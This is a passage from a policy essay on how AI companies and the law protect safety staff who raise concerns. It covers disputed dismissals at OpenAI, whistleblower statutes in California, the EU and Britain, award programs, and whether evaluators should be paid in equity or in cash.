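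Their letter also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The two employees appear to have been right, but the company went ahead anyway. This shows that executives can disregard a valid warning, though it doesn't explain why OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

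The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but on November 16 OpenAI announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to get rid of its outside critics. But Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of that, though he welcomed them as a voluntary step with credible partners.

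For employees, the important restriction is on who may talk to the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI approves in advance which staff may speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the company must be brought in before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. That answers the complaint about access but does little for a frightened employee, because the company would learn from the request whom the assessor wanted to hear from.

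### Why outsiders cannot settle such cases

A company that fires someone for a serious breach of confidentiality will usually say that the person broke its rules and decline to give details, and so will a company that used a minor breach as a pretext. The company can have good reasons for staying silent, such as the employee's privacy, the sensitivity of the information and the risk of a lawsuit. The dismissed employee sees only the part of the investigation that the company chooses to reveal, and has a strong incentive to present the story favorably. More public statements from either side will therefore do little to show whether the breach was serious or a pretext.

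The timing and circumstances help only a little in judging whether this was retaliation. All three researchers had posted in September about safety or the case for slowing down, which makes retaliation more plausible. But more than a thousand employees of the top AI companies had signed an open letter in July calling for such a slowdown, and most of them evidently kept their jobs.

Even proof that the researchers broke a rule would not rule out retaliation, since the company might tolerate the same conduct in others. Suppose an investigator found that 40 employees had used disappearing messages with outside researchers, and that 8 of them were outspoken critics of the company. Suppose also that the company had fired 3 of the 40, all critics. If it had picked 3 at random, the chance of picking only critics would be about 0.6%. The investigator would still need to check whether those 3 had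 shared something worse than the others had. Outsiders do not have any of these numbers, and the dismissed employees probably don't either.

The same difficulty appears in a dispute from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Her opposition to the product does not show whether the accusation is true, and it could have contributed to her dismissal even if she did discriminate.

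An earlier case looks more like Korbak's and Balesni's. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. According to his account, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the company said it fired him for sharing a planning document on safety and security with outside researchers for comment. He said that he had first removed what he considered sensitive, and that sharing such documents was normal practice at the time. He had also complained to the board about the company's security. OpenAI denied that his complaints led to his dismissal. If sharing safety ideas with outsiders was a gray area in 2024, the company had two years to write a clearer rule.

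A court can find out more than the public can, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. A former xAI engineer has sued the company in California, claiming that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and many end in confidential settlements. Even a state government can have trouble getting records. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which concerns OpenAI's control of its models, alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with a few public documents, blog posts and redacted messages.

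### Making a dismissal reviewable

A company could make these disputes much easier to resolve. A simple first step is to write down, before dismissing a member of the safety staff, which rule the person broke, what they did and when, and what evidence supports the charge. The employee should get a copy, with anything truly secret in a separate annex. Korbak could not then have complained that he received nothing in writing. Written reasons could be used against the company in court, which may worry it, but this is part of their value, because a manager who has committed to one explanation cannot later replace it with a better one.

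Someone outside the chain of command should then review the decision before it takes effect. The later check on retaliation in OpenAI's written policy comes too late for someone who has already lost their job. The reviewer might be an outside lawyer appointed by the board's safety committee, with access to the investigation file and to earlier cases in which employees broke the same rule. Comparing those cases is the most useful part of the review, as the example of the 40 employees shows. If the company fears a leak, it can suspend the person's access to its systems at once while continuing their pay and vesting.

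A poor performer could file a safety concern just before a bad performance review and become very hard to dismiss. A time limit on the dismissal review reduces this problem. If a company dismisses five safety staff a year and each dismissal review takes ten working days, the cost is 50 days of pay and some legal fees, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The reviewer will often approve the dismissal, and should be able to, because a process that always sided with the employee would not be credible.

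Written rules on talking to evaluators would prevent some of the disputes. Staff who work with METR or Apollo need to know what information they can share, which messaging systems they can use, how long they must keep the messages, and whom to ask when unsure. The company should promise not to punish anyone who follows these rules in good faith, even if it later regrets the disclosure. OpenAI's list of approved contacts is one such rule, and it should make people on the list safer than Korbak was. It would be better if it also let any employee approach an assessor in confidence and required the assessor to protect trade secrets. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is a useful safeguard because outsiders could then learn if OpenAI interpreted the rules too narrowly.

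Even with these measures, a determined executive could still invent a reason, but would have to deceive a reviewer who has the file, which is harder than issuing a short statement to the press.

Nuclear regulators in the United States have gone further and do not wait for proof of a motive. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that workers at a plant are afraid to raise concerns, it can publish a "chilled work environment letter" asking the operator how it will fix the problem. It sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority in 2016 about control room staff at the Watts Bar plant. The approach suits AI companies well, because even a justified dismissal can frighten staff if the employer explains it badly. But the commission has inspectors at every operating plant and can shut a plant down, and no regulator has comparable knowledge of AI companies or power over them.

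### Protection for reporting lawbreaking

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone broke the law. Under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, for example, an employer may not retaliate against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a law has been violated and tells the government, a manager or someone at the company with authority to investigate. The section covers employees in any role, including safety staff, but it does not protect an employee who warns that a lawful product is about to hurt many people.

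*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024, responded to this gap. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the others had worked at Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat. They argued that ordinary protection was insufficient because governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. They asked the companies to accept four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that prohibited criticism about risks, or use employees' vested equity to discourage it. They would provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would support "a culture of open criticism". They would not retaliate against staff who went public with confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*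 (2024).

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other processes have failed. An employee who is wrong about the danger could publish secrets that help a competitor or a criminal. The letter proposed making internal processes good enough that few employees would need to go public. A company could reasonably insist that employees first use a fast appeal to an independent body, but it has a weaker case for demanding silence if it offers no such appeal.

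### Protection for reporting danger in California

California's SB 53 partly closes the gap. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a violation of the act or, even if the company has broken no law, a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right. Developers also may not use contracts or policies to prevent these disclosures.

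The act protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or third-party evaluators. Korbak and Balesni would probably qualify as covered employees, and the act would protect a warning to their managers if the danger were great enough. But it would apparently not protect the same warning to METR, even though OpenAI had invited METR in to look for such dangers. A small and sensible amendment would add evaluators the company has invited in to the list of recipients.

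The burden of proof favors employees. An employee who sues must show that a protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the retaliation, meaning it played some part in the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

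The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies, divides the burden of proof in much the same way, and its early results should temper expectations. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined the law's first three years and found that employees won only 3.6% of cases at the initial stage and 6.5% of those they appealed to an administrative judge. Some of the losing cases were surely weak, but many employees lost on technical questions about whether the law covered them or their disclosure, before anyone decided why the company had acted. Companies can raise similar arguments under SB 53, such as disputing whether a pretraining engineer was responsible for managing safety risks or whether a danger was "specific and substantial" enough.

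Companies also affect how well their employees are protected through the wording of their safety frameworks. Large frontier developers must comply with the framework they publish, so skipping a test it requires may violate the act. If it does, an evaluator who reports the skipped test is reporting lawbreaking and does not have to show a danger of catastrophe. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", the evaluator would have to show that danger. A precise framework therefore protects safety staff as well as the public, but this also gives cautious company lawyers a reason to prefer a vague one.

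### Europe and Britain

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees, and protects reports made inside the company or directly to an authority. It also protects people who go public if the authority does not act in time, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. If a whistleblower then suffers a disadvantage, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to show that it had other good reasons.

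Since August 2, 2026, the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting website in November 2025. The directive protects only reports about breaches, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that knowingly releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards is probably breaking that duty. Because the duty is so broad, many reports of danger are also reports of a breach. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice have also accepted that a good safety culture includes not retaliating against staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks.

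The weakness of European protection is that most safety staff at the largest developers work in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels but would probably struggle to use European law to challenge a dismissal under a Californian contract.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where British law applies. Since 1998, that law has protected workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger and that disclosing this is in the public interest. They do not need to identify a broken law or predict 50 casualties, so on this point an evaluator in London has a simpler case than one in San Francisco. The protection is strongest for reports to the employer or to an official body and much weaker for disclosures to the press.

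### Federal proposals

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could complain to the Department of Labor and go to federal court if the department took too long. They could win reinstatement and double back pay, and a company could not use an employment contract to force the dispute into private arbitration.

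The bill would close several gaps in SB 53. It has no 50-casualty threshold, is not restricted to safety staff, and covers reports to Congress. Its supporters have also tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which usually passes even when few other bills do, but as of early December 2026 it is still a proposal. Broader legislation such as the Great American AI Act needs to be assessed for its effect on state law as well as for what it adds, because a federal act that overrode SB 53 without an equally strong ban on retaliation would leave safety staff in California worse off.

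The table compares how these laws treat the two kinds of report.

| Law | Who has protection | Reports of lawbreaking | Reports of a lawful danger | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | Yes | No | Government, managers, internal investigators |
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Yes, for breaches of the act | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, internal investigators |
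| EU directive with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, applicants | Yes | Not directly, but the duty to reduce systemic risk covers many | The company, authorities, the public as a last resort |
| British law | Workers | Yes | Yes, if anyone's health or safety is at risk | The employer, official bodies, others under stricter conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Yes, for federal law on AI | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Managers, regulators, Congress |

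Lawmakers have been readier to protect reports of lawbreaking than reports of danger because a judge can compare conduct with a statute, but has no comparable standard for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Protecting every sincere worry would also make it hard for managers to settle ordinary disagreements. The phrase "reasonable cause to believe" deals with much of this problem, because the judge has to decide only whether a competent person with the same evidence could have been alarmed. An evaluator with a written test result would usually meet that test, while someone with a general feeling that the company is moving too fast would not.

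### Paying people to report

Legal protection reduces what whistleblowers lose by reporting, and some laws also offer them a financial award. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. By September 2024, it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Under the older False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of the money recovered.

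These awards appear to bring out more information. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. The False Claims Act often applies in health care because the government pays many of the bills, but health care differs from other industries in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, tested the effect better by using court rulings that made awards under the act more generous in some parts of the country. Whistleblowers there filed more lawsuits. The extra cases do not seem to have been frivolous, since the Justice Department spent longer investigating them and joined a larger share.

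Awards may also prevent fraud. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower awards with companies whose employees could already claim them under state law. They estimated that the SEC's program made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at the newly exposed companies.

The limited evidence available suggests that most employees who take information to the government report internally first. As noted earlier, three quarters of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had first raised the problem internally. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for awards, found a share of about 90% among employees who had sued under the False Claims Act. Companies have objected to the SEC's program from the beginning because they expected employees to bypass internal channels and save their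 information for the government, and these figures weigh against that objection. But the figures cover only people who reported outside their companies, so they cannot show how many internal reports the companies would have received without the awards.

The rules can encourage or discourage internal reporting. If an employee reports to the company first and to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the report as made on the date of the internal one. It may also increase an award for someone who used the internal system and reduce one for someone who delayed unreasonably. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the same statute's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager has to rely on weaker laws, which probably discourages internal reporting more than the prospect of a distant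 award does.

An award program for AI whistleblowers would be hard to fund. The SEC can pay large awards because it collects large penalties, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and gives whistleblowers no share. If the state did pay 30%, and a report had a 20% chance of leading to the maximum penalty, the expected award would be $60,000, less than the $210,000 the researcher in the earlier example expected to lose by speaking up. If the danger breaks no law, there is no penalty to share. A legislature could instead pay fixed awards from public money, but somebody would have to judge which warnings deserved one.

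Money may also matter less to this group than to others. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, asked employees how they would react to misconduct under different legal arrangements. They concluded that awards can be unnecessary or even harmful where people already feel a strong moral duty to report, as many safety researchers do. Replacing their lost pay and covering their legal costs would deal with the actual obstacle, with less risk than an award that colleagues would see a warning as mercenary.

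If a government introduces whistleblower awards for AI, it could model the rules for safety staff on the SEC's rules for compliance officers and internal auditors. Because finding problems is their job, the SEC normally does not pay them for taking what they find straight to the government. They become eligible once 120 days have passed since they told the responsible people at the company, or sooner if waiting would probably lead to serious harm to investors. The same principle would suit an AI company if the wait were shorter. A developer can finish testing a model and release it worldwide in much less than 120 days, so the wait would have to be a matter of days, and end at launch if that came first.

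## Paying safety staff in cash or in equity

Awards and damages reach employees long after they speak up. Before they do, a company can change what they stand to lose by changing how it pays them. AI companies pay heavily in equity, meaning shares or rights to acquire them. This gives safety staff reason to be cautious about speaking up, because they forfeit part of their equity if the company dismisses them, and all of it may lose value if the company takes their advice.

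### How equity pay works

A company usually promises new employees a block of shares that vests, or becomes theirs, in installments over several years. A safety lead with $3 million in shares at today's price, of which $1 million has vested, would normally lose the other $2 million if dismissed. A new employer may offer its own shares, but these are unlikely to cover the whole loss if the old company has grown quickly. If the old company's share price has doubled since the original promise, a new employer that matched the shares' original value would replace only half of the $2 million.

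Some companies grant stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed now. Bad news lowers the value of options by a larger percentage than the value of shares. For example, an option to buy at $80 yields a $20 profit when the share trades at $100. If the share falls 5%, to $95, the profit falls 25%, to $15.

Employees of a private company can usually sell even their vested shares only when the company arranges a sale to investors, known as a tender offer. The company can decide who takes part, so a former employee may depend on its goodwill for years after leaving.

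A public listing removes most of that dependence. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), current and former employees and other insiders, except the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. More shares become available for sale from December 15 and over the following year. Even after a listing, though, employees who are dismissed lose their unvested shares.

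Public trading also gives everyone a daily share price to worry about. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 two days later, so a holding worth $3 million at the opening would have lost about $620,000 by the end of that week. Swings this large may hide the effect of any one safety decision, but bad news still leaves the price lower than it would otherwise have been. An evaluator who has just found a serious danger may also be unable to sell, since US law forbids trading on important information that the public doesn't have.

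### What a delay costs the person who recommends it

Suppose the safety lead recommends delaying a model, the company agrees, and its share price falls by 5%. The lead's $3 million in equity loses $150,000 in value, while a colleague paid the same amount in cash loses nothing.

This loss works differently from retaliation. Retaliation can follow whether or not the company acts on a warning, but the share price falls only if the company does act. If K is the speaker's loss from the lower share price, the rule for speaking up becomes

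q × (V − K) + R > p × L + c

In the earlier example, where the company had a 5% chance of acting, V had to exceed $4.2 million. Adding a K of $150,000 raises that threshold to $4.35 million, an increase of about 4%. If the chance of action is 50%, the same K raises the threshold from $420,000 to $570,000, an increase of more than a third. The effect on the share price therefore matters more at a company that listens to warnings than at one that ignores them, where fear of dismissal is by far the larger problem.

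The size of the loss also depends on what else the company sells. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising. If a delayed model cut Alphabet's share price by only 0.5%, the same $3 million holding would lose $15,000.

### What happened when lawyers became executives

Nobody appears to have tested how equity affects AI safety staff. The closest evidence concerns corporate lawyers, who must approve certain decisions and are supposed to act as gatekeepers by refusing when the rules require it. Many are now also senior executives who help plan the business and hold executive-level equity stakes.

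Morse, Wang and Wu (2016), in *Executive Lawyers*, studied large American companies between 1995 and 2012. They first asked whether it helps to have a lawyer among the best-paid executives. They compared 536 firms that hired one with 792 that did not, matched on industry, year, size, profitability, past violations and other characteristics. For each firm, they measured the change from the two years before the hire to the two years after, so a lasting difference between the two groups could not produce the result.

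Firms that hired an executive lawyer had 50% fewer compliance breaches (accounting violations and insider trading pursued by the SEC) than the matched firms. They also had 32% fewer monitoring breaches, a broader category that covers securities fraud and other lawsuits. These figures could understate the lawyers' effect, since some firms may have hired a lawyer because they expected trouble. If firms made other reforms at the same time, some of the difference could be due to those instead, but Morse and colleagues found no sign that firms changed their boards or shareholder protections when they hired the lawyer.

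Firms that give lawyers a lot of equity may be riskier to begin with, so comparing firms by equity alone would not isolate the effect of pay. The researchers instead divided 414 hires into lawyers who came from other companies and those who came from law firms. They assumed that lawyers fresh from a law firm keep the habits of the profession for a while and respond less to equity, whereas lawyers used to corporate life respond at once. If equity draws lawyers away from preventing trouble, larger holdings should go with more breaches mainly among the corporate hires.

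In one paper, hiring an executive lawyer reduced securities fraud by 31.4% on average, but by only 6.6% when the lawyer's pay was strongly tied to the share price. The difference of 24.8 percentage points is about four-fifths of the benefit. The paper's abstract describes it as "25% fewer breaches", which could be misread as a loss of only a quarter of the benefit.

"Strongly tied" meant a 1% move in the share price changed the lawyer's wealth by about $22,000 more than average at the time of hiring. An extra $2.2 million in shares would have the same effect, so the safety lead's $3 million is well within the range that mattered in the study.

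Equity had no detectable effect on compliance breaches. Morse and colleagues attribute this to the penalties, because lawyers personally sign the relevant filings and can lose their careers over them. In other areas, lawyers have more freedom to decide what to look into. *Professor Asks The Wrong Question About Lawyers' Role* quotes a similar conclusion from law professor Sung Hui Kim's review of the wider research: general counsel are effective but conflicted gatekeepers, who police serious illegality but tolerate "a good deal of aggressive and perhaps unethical conduct". Much of what AI safety staff do resembles the discretionary work where the lawyers did worse, because the law may require a certain test but rarely specifies how hard an evaluator must pursue an odd result.

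The finding on pay is weaker than the one on hiring. It depends on the assumption about law firms, and in the strictest version of the analysis the effect on general lawsuits was not statistically significant. Morse and colleagues also think the lawyers may simply have spent more time on business development, as their employers wanted. An evaluator without product duties has no business work to switch to, but can still choose to study a risk that is unlikely to delay anything.

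### Stock options and whistleblowing

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied 784 shareholder lawsuits over misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011 in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*. They asked whether the companies had given ordinary employees unusually large numbers of stock options during the misreporting. Options could give employees a reason to stay quiet, because false accounts usually inflate the share price and option holders gain from the deception until someone exposes it.

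During the misreporting, these companies granted ordinary staff options covering an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at a control group, according to a summary by Posner (2016). They had granted 2.17% before the misreporting began, and granted 1.67% after it became public. Call and colleagues also found that, among the misreporting companies, those where an employee blew the whistle had granted options covering 1.37% of their shares, compared with 2.44% at the rest.

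The amounts make it harder to believe that companies were buying silence, although the pattern fits that explanation. At a company worth $1 billion with 5,000 employees, the gap between 2.44% and 1.37% would come to options on $10.7 million of shares, or about $2,100 of shares per employee, and an option is normally worth less than the share it covers. That seems very little for keeping quiet about fraud. The company could pay more to the few people likely to discover the fraud, but only if it could guess who they were.

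Call and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is circumstantial, since they could not observe why anyone spoke or stayed silent. Sloan (2016), discussing their study, agreed and called the evidence "puzzling in several respects". Fast-growing companies, for example, may both rely more on options and be more tempted to exaggerate their results. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) later found that when ordinary employees received more options, companies did more to manipulate their reported earnings through real business decisions, such as the timing of spending. The link was weaker where outsiders monitored the company closely, and neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained it. This makes it more plausible that options affect how staff behave, though it leaves open whether managers grant them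 for that purpose.

The motive for granting equity matters less at AI companies than it did in these fraud cases. AI companies grant equity to attract scarce researchers and to tie everyone's fortunes to the company's success, but it also gives safety staff a reason to stay quiet, even if no one intended that.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used equity to keep departing employees quiet. It asked them to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that such terms appear to go back to 2017.

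Employees expect to lose unvested shares when they leave, but vested shares are supposed to be theirs and are often most of what a long-serving employee owns. Threatening those shares also let OpenAI keep power over former employees, who no longer had a job or promotion to protect and would have been among its freest critics without the agreement.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years there, working mainly on forecasting for its governance and safety teams. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put his equity at risk. In May he disclosed that this equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets later estimated it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wanted to keep the right to criticize the company later, though he said he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

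That is a lot of money to give up for a right to speak that one may never use, so it is easy to see why others signed. Because the agreement itself was secret, someone deciding whether to sign could not easily learn whether anyone had refused or what had happened to them. Outsiders could not know that former employees were silent partly to keep their shares, and could have mistaken the silence for satisfaction with the company's safety work.

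Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on May 17 and later told an interviewer that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. On May 18, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity, apologized, and denied having known about the provisions. Vox then published documents that indicated otherwise and reported that senior executives, including Altman, had signed off on them. Their signatures make the company responsible for the threats in those clauses, even if the executives did not read every clause.

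On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed its exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company would also drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release people who had already signed, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticize them. That exception probably applied mostly to senior people who had been able to negotiate, and who may also have known the most.

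OpenAI reversed course quickly, but only after the secret became public. It also kept a less visible way to pressure former employees, since Piper had reported that it could exclude them from tender offers. Former employees who keep their shares but can't sell them still have reason to avoid criticizing the company. AIWI notes an estimate that more than 500 former employees had signed the agreement, of whom only five have publicly confirmed their release. Most of the others may not have wanted to announce anything, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

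Anthropic had put similar terms into its standard severance agreements. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June 1 and would not enforce the ones already signed, according to AIWI. A dismissed employee may badly need severance, so tying it to these terms puts strong pressure on them to accept. California's SB 53 bans such terms only for the disclosures it protects, and those don't include criticism such as a former employee's view that a company is reckless.

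### The proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash

Later in 2024, the researcher Adam Scholl argued that AI companies should pay cash instead of equity to the people responsible for raising the alarm. Almost everyone at the leading companies, including those who decide whether a model is safe to build and release, receives much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models.

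One objection to paying evaluators in cash is that they would leave for better-paid work. Replacing shares with cash of equal value doesn't cut their pay on the day of the grant, and many people would prefer the cash because it is risky to depend on one employer for both salary and savings. But AI researchers have watched shares multiply in value. If $1 million in shares triples, a colleague who took cash ends up $2 million behind. A company could offer a premium, such as $1.3 million in cash for each $1 million in shares, but no premium it could reasonably afford would match the best outcomes for shareholders. Evaluators also couldn't be allowed to buy their employer's shares with the cash, because that would restore the conflict of interest, or a competitor's, because that would give them a reason to favor delay.

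Lack of money is a weak reason for the largest companies not to pay safety staff in cash. Suppose a company has 200 people in these roles and replaces $1.5 million a year in equity for each of them, the average at OpenAI, with cash. It would need $300 million a year and would issue fewer shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the company's filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times as much. Anthropic has also committed about $800 billion to computing, so the cost of paying evaluators in cash would be very small by comparison. A startup with only a year's money in the bank has a better case for paying in shares.

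Equity gives evaluators some reason to be careful, because shareholders lose money in disasters too, but this reason is often too weak. Consider a case where releasing a model now risks an accident that would make the company's shares worthless, and a delay would reduce the risk but cut the share price by 5%. A shareholder gains from the delay only if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than about 5 percentage points. If it lowers the chance from 3% to 1%, the shareholder does better by releasing now, whether they own $3,000 or $3 million in shares. For society, that reduction of 2 percentage points could easily justify the delay if the accident might kill thousands of people. Shareholders' losses are limited because a share price can't fall below zero, however many people are hurt, and an employee who sells before the accident loses nothing.

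*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) used experiments to test how stock pay affects managers' willingness to report wrongdoing. When whistleblowers could earn large rewards, managers with restricted stock, which they couldn't sell for a time, could be more willing to report than managers with unrestricted stock. Without such rewards, restricted stock could discourage reporting. AI whistleblowers in the United States have no award program of their own, so the favorable result is hard to apply to them.

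The effect of vesting timing also depends on the circumstances. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, gave 211 participants different versions of a case. When options were about to vest, participants were most willing to report if the options were already profitable, but when vesting was far off, they were most willing if the options were not. People whose profitable options are about to vest may want to stop the damage quickly, or they may intend to sell first, as half of the participants who held options in real life said they would on discovering a fraud. *Restricted Stock Is on the Rise* (2022) found that longer vesting was associated with more reporting at public companies and less at private ones. These findings come from hypothetical fraud cases and don't justify designing a vesting schedule around them.

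The third objection is that if everyone else owns part of the company, an evaluator paid in cash may seem like an outsider, and colleagues may be slower to share problems or accept bad news. A warning is also more convincing from an evaluator with equity who loses $150,000 by giving it. But if the prospect of that loss keeps other evaluators quiet, or makes them readier to accept a reassuring explanation, the company will receive fewer warnings, though more credible ones.

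Cash can look like a lesser form of pay than equity, depending largely on who gets it. Accounting firms forbid their audit partners to own shares in the companies they audit, and this doesn't make the partners seem unimportant. The comparison is imperfect because auditors are outsiders. An AI company could reduce the stigma by putting its most senior safety staff on cash first, at the same total pay as their peers in research. If it starts with junior evaluators, colleagues will conclude that cash is for less important staff.

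The proposal doesn't change executives' incentives, and none of these replies addresses that. An evaluator paid in cash can report a danger freely, but an executive with $500 million in shares still decides what to do about it, and would lose $25 million from the same 5% fall. Scholl's argument also applies to decision-makers, but founders are unlikely to give up their shares, which is one reason to look at rules for recovering executives' pay.

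### Comparing the variants

A company that won't stop paying its safety staff in equity can still change what they stand to lose. The table uses the example of the safety lead with $3 million in shares, $2 million of them unvested.

| Arrangement | Loss if the share price falls 5% | Loss on dismissal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equity | $150,000 | $2 million | Both conflicts remain |
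| Cash of equal value | None | Future pay, which a new employer may match | No share in the company's growth |
| Faster vesting on dismissal | $150,000 | None of the shares | The company may allege misconduct to avoid it |
| Vested shares in a blind trust | $100,000 once the trustee has sold them | $2 million | Unvested shares stay exposed |
| $1 million in guaranteed severance | $150,000 | $1 million | Often comes with a promise of silence |

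With faster vesting, an employee gets all their promised shares at once if the company dismisses them. This is cheap because the company pays only when it dismisses someone. Five dismissals a year at $2 million each would cost $10 million. Most companies would reasonably insist on an exception for misconduct, since otherwise an employee could steal a model's source code and leave with every share. But OpenAI alleged misconduct against all three of the researchers it dismissed in October 2026. If the employer alone decides what counts as misconduct, employees will lack protection when the reason for their dismissal is disputed. The outside reviewer who examines a dismissal should therefore also decide whether the shares vest. Faster vesting also would not have helped Coxon, who resigned, and a company could sideline an evaluator until they resigned too.

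In a blind trust, a trustee holds the shares and may sell them without telling the owner. The owner knows which shares went in, so the trust hides their holdings only after the trustee has started selling, and at a private company there may be no buyer. Once a company is listed, a standing order to sell each batch of shares as it vests achieves nearly the same result more simply. Because the evaluator sets up the order before learning of any particular danger, it also protects them against suspicion of insider trading.

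Guaranteed severance is a fixed payment on dismissal. It helps most with the immediate fear of being unable to pay rent or a lawyer, and it is easier to value than shares in a private company. The guarantee has to be in the contract from the day the employee joins, because a company that offers the money only at the exit can ask for silence in return, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their exit agreements. The contract should also entitle the employee to the payment without signing anything further.

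A company could also combine these arrangements. For the few people whose findings go directly into a release decision, cash and guaranteed severance would remove most of both conflicts, and a scheduled sale could handle shares they already own. For the rest of the safety staff, faster vesting under independent review is probably better. It addresses the threat of dismissal, which in the example was the larger deterrent at a company unlikely to act on a warning. It also lets staff keep their shares, so they aren't drawn to another team to get them.

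## Performance reviews, promotion and rank

An evaluator with a cash salary and guaranteed severance still gets a performance review. The rating affects raises, promotions and, if the company cuts staff, who is laid off first. A manager who would never dismiss anyone over a safety warning may still rate the person who gave it slightly below a colleague who caused no trouble, and may believe the rating is fair.

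### Why prevention earns little credit

Suppose an evaluator's work cuts the chance of a serious accident in a given year from 2% to 1%. If such an accident would do $1 billion of damage, the work is worth $10 million a year. But the evaluator's reviewers will almost certainly see a year without an accident whether or not the work helped. Even 50 quiet years would be weak evidence that it did, since the chance of that is about 61% with the evaluator's work and 36% without it. By contrast, a colleague who launched a feature can report how many people use it.

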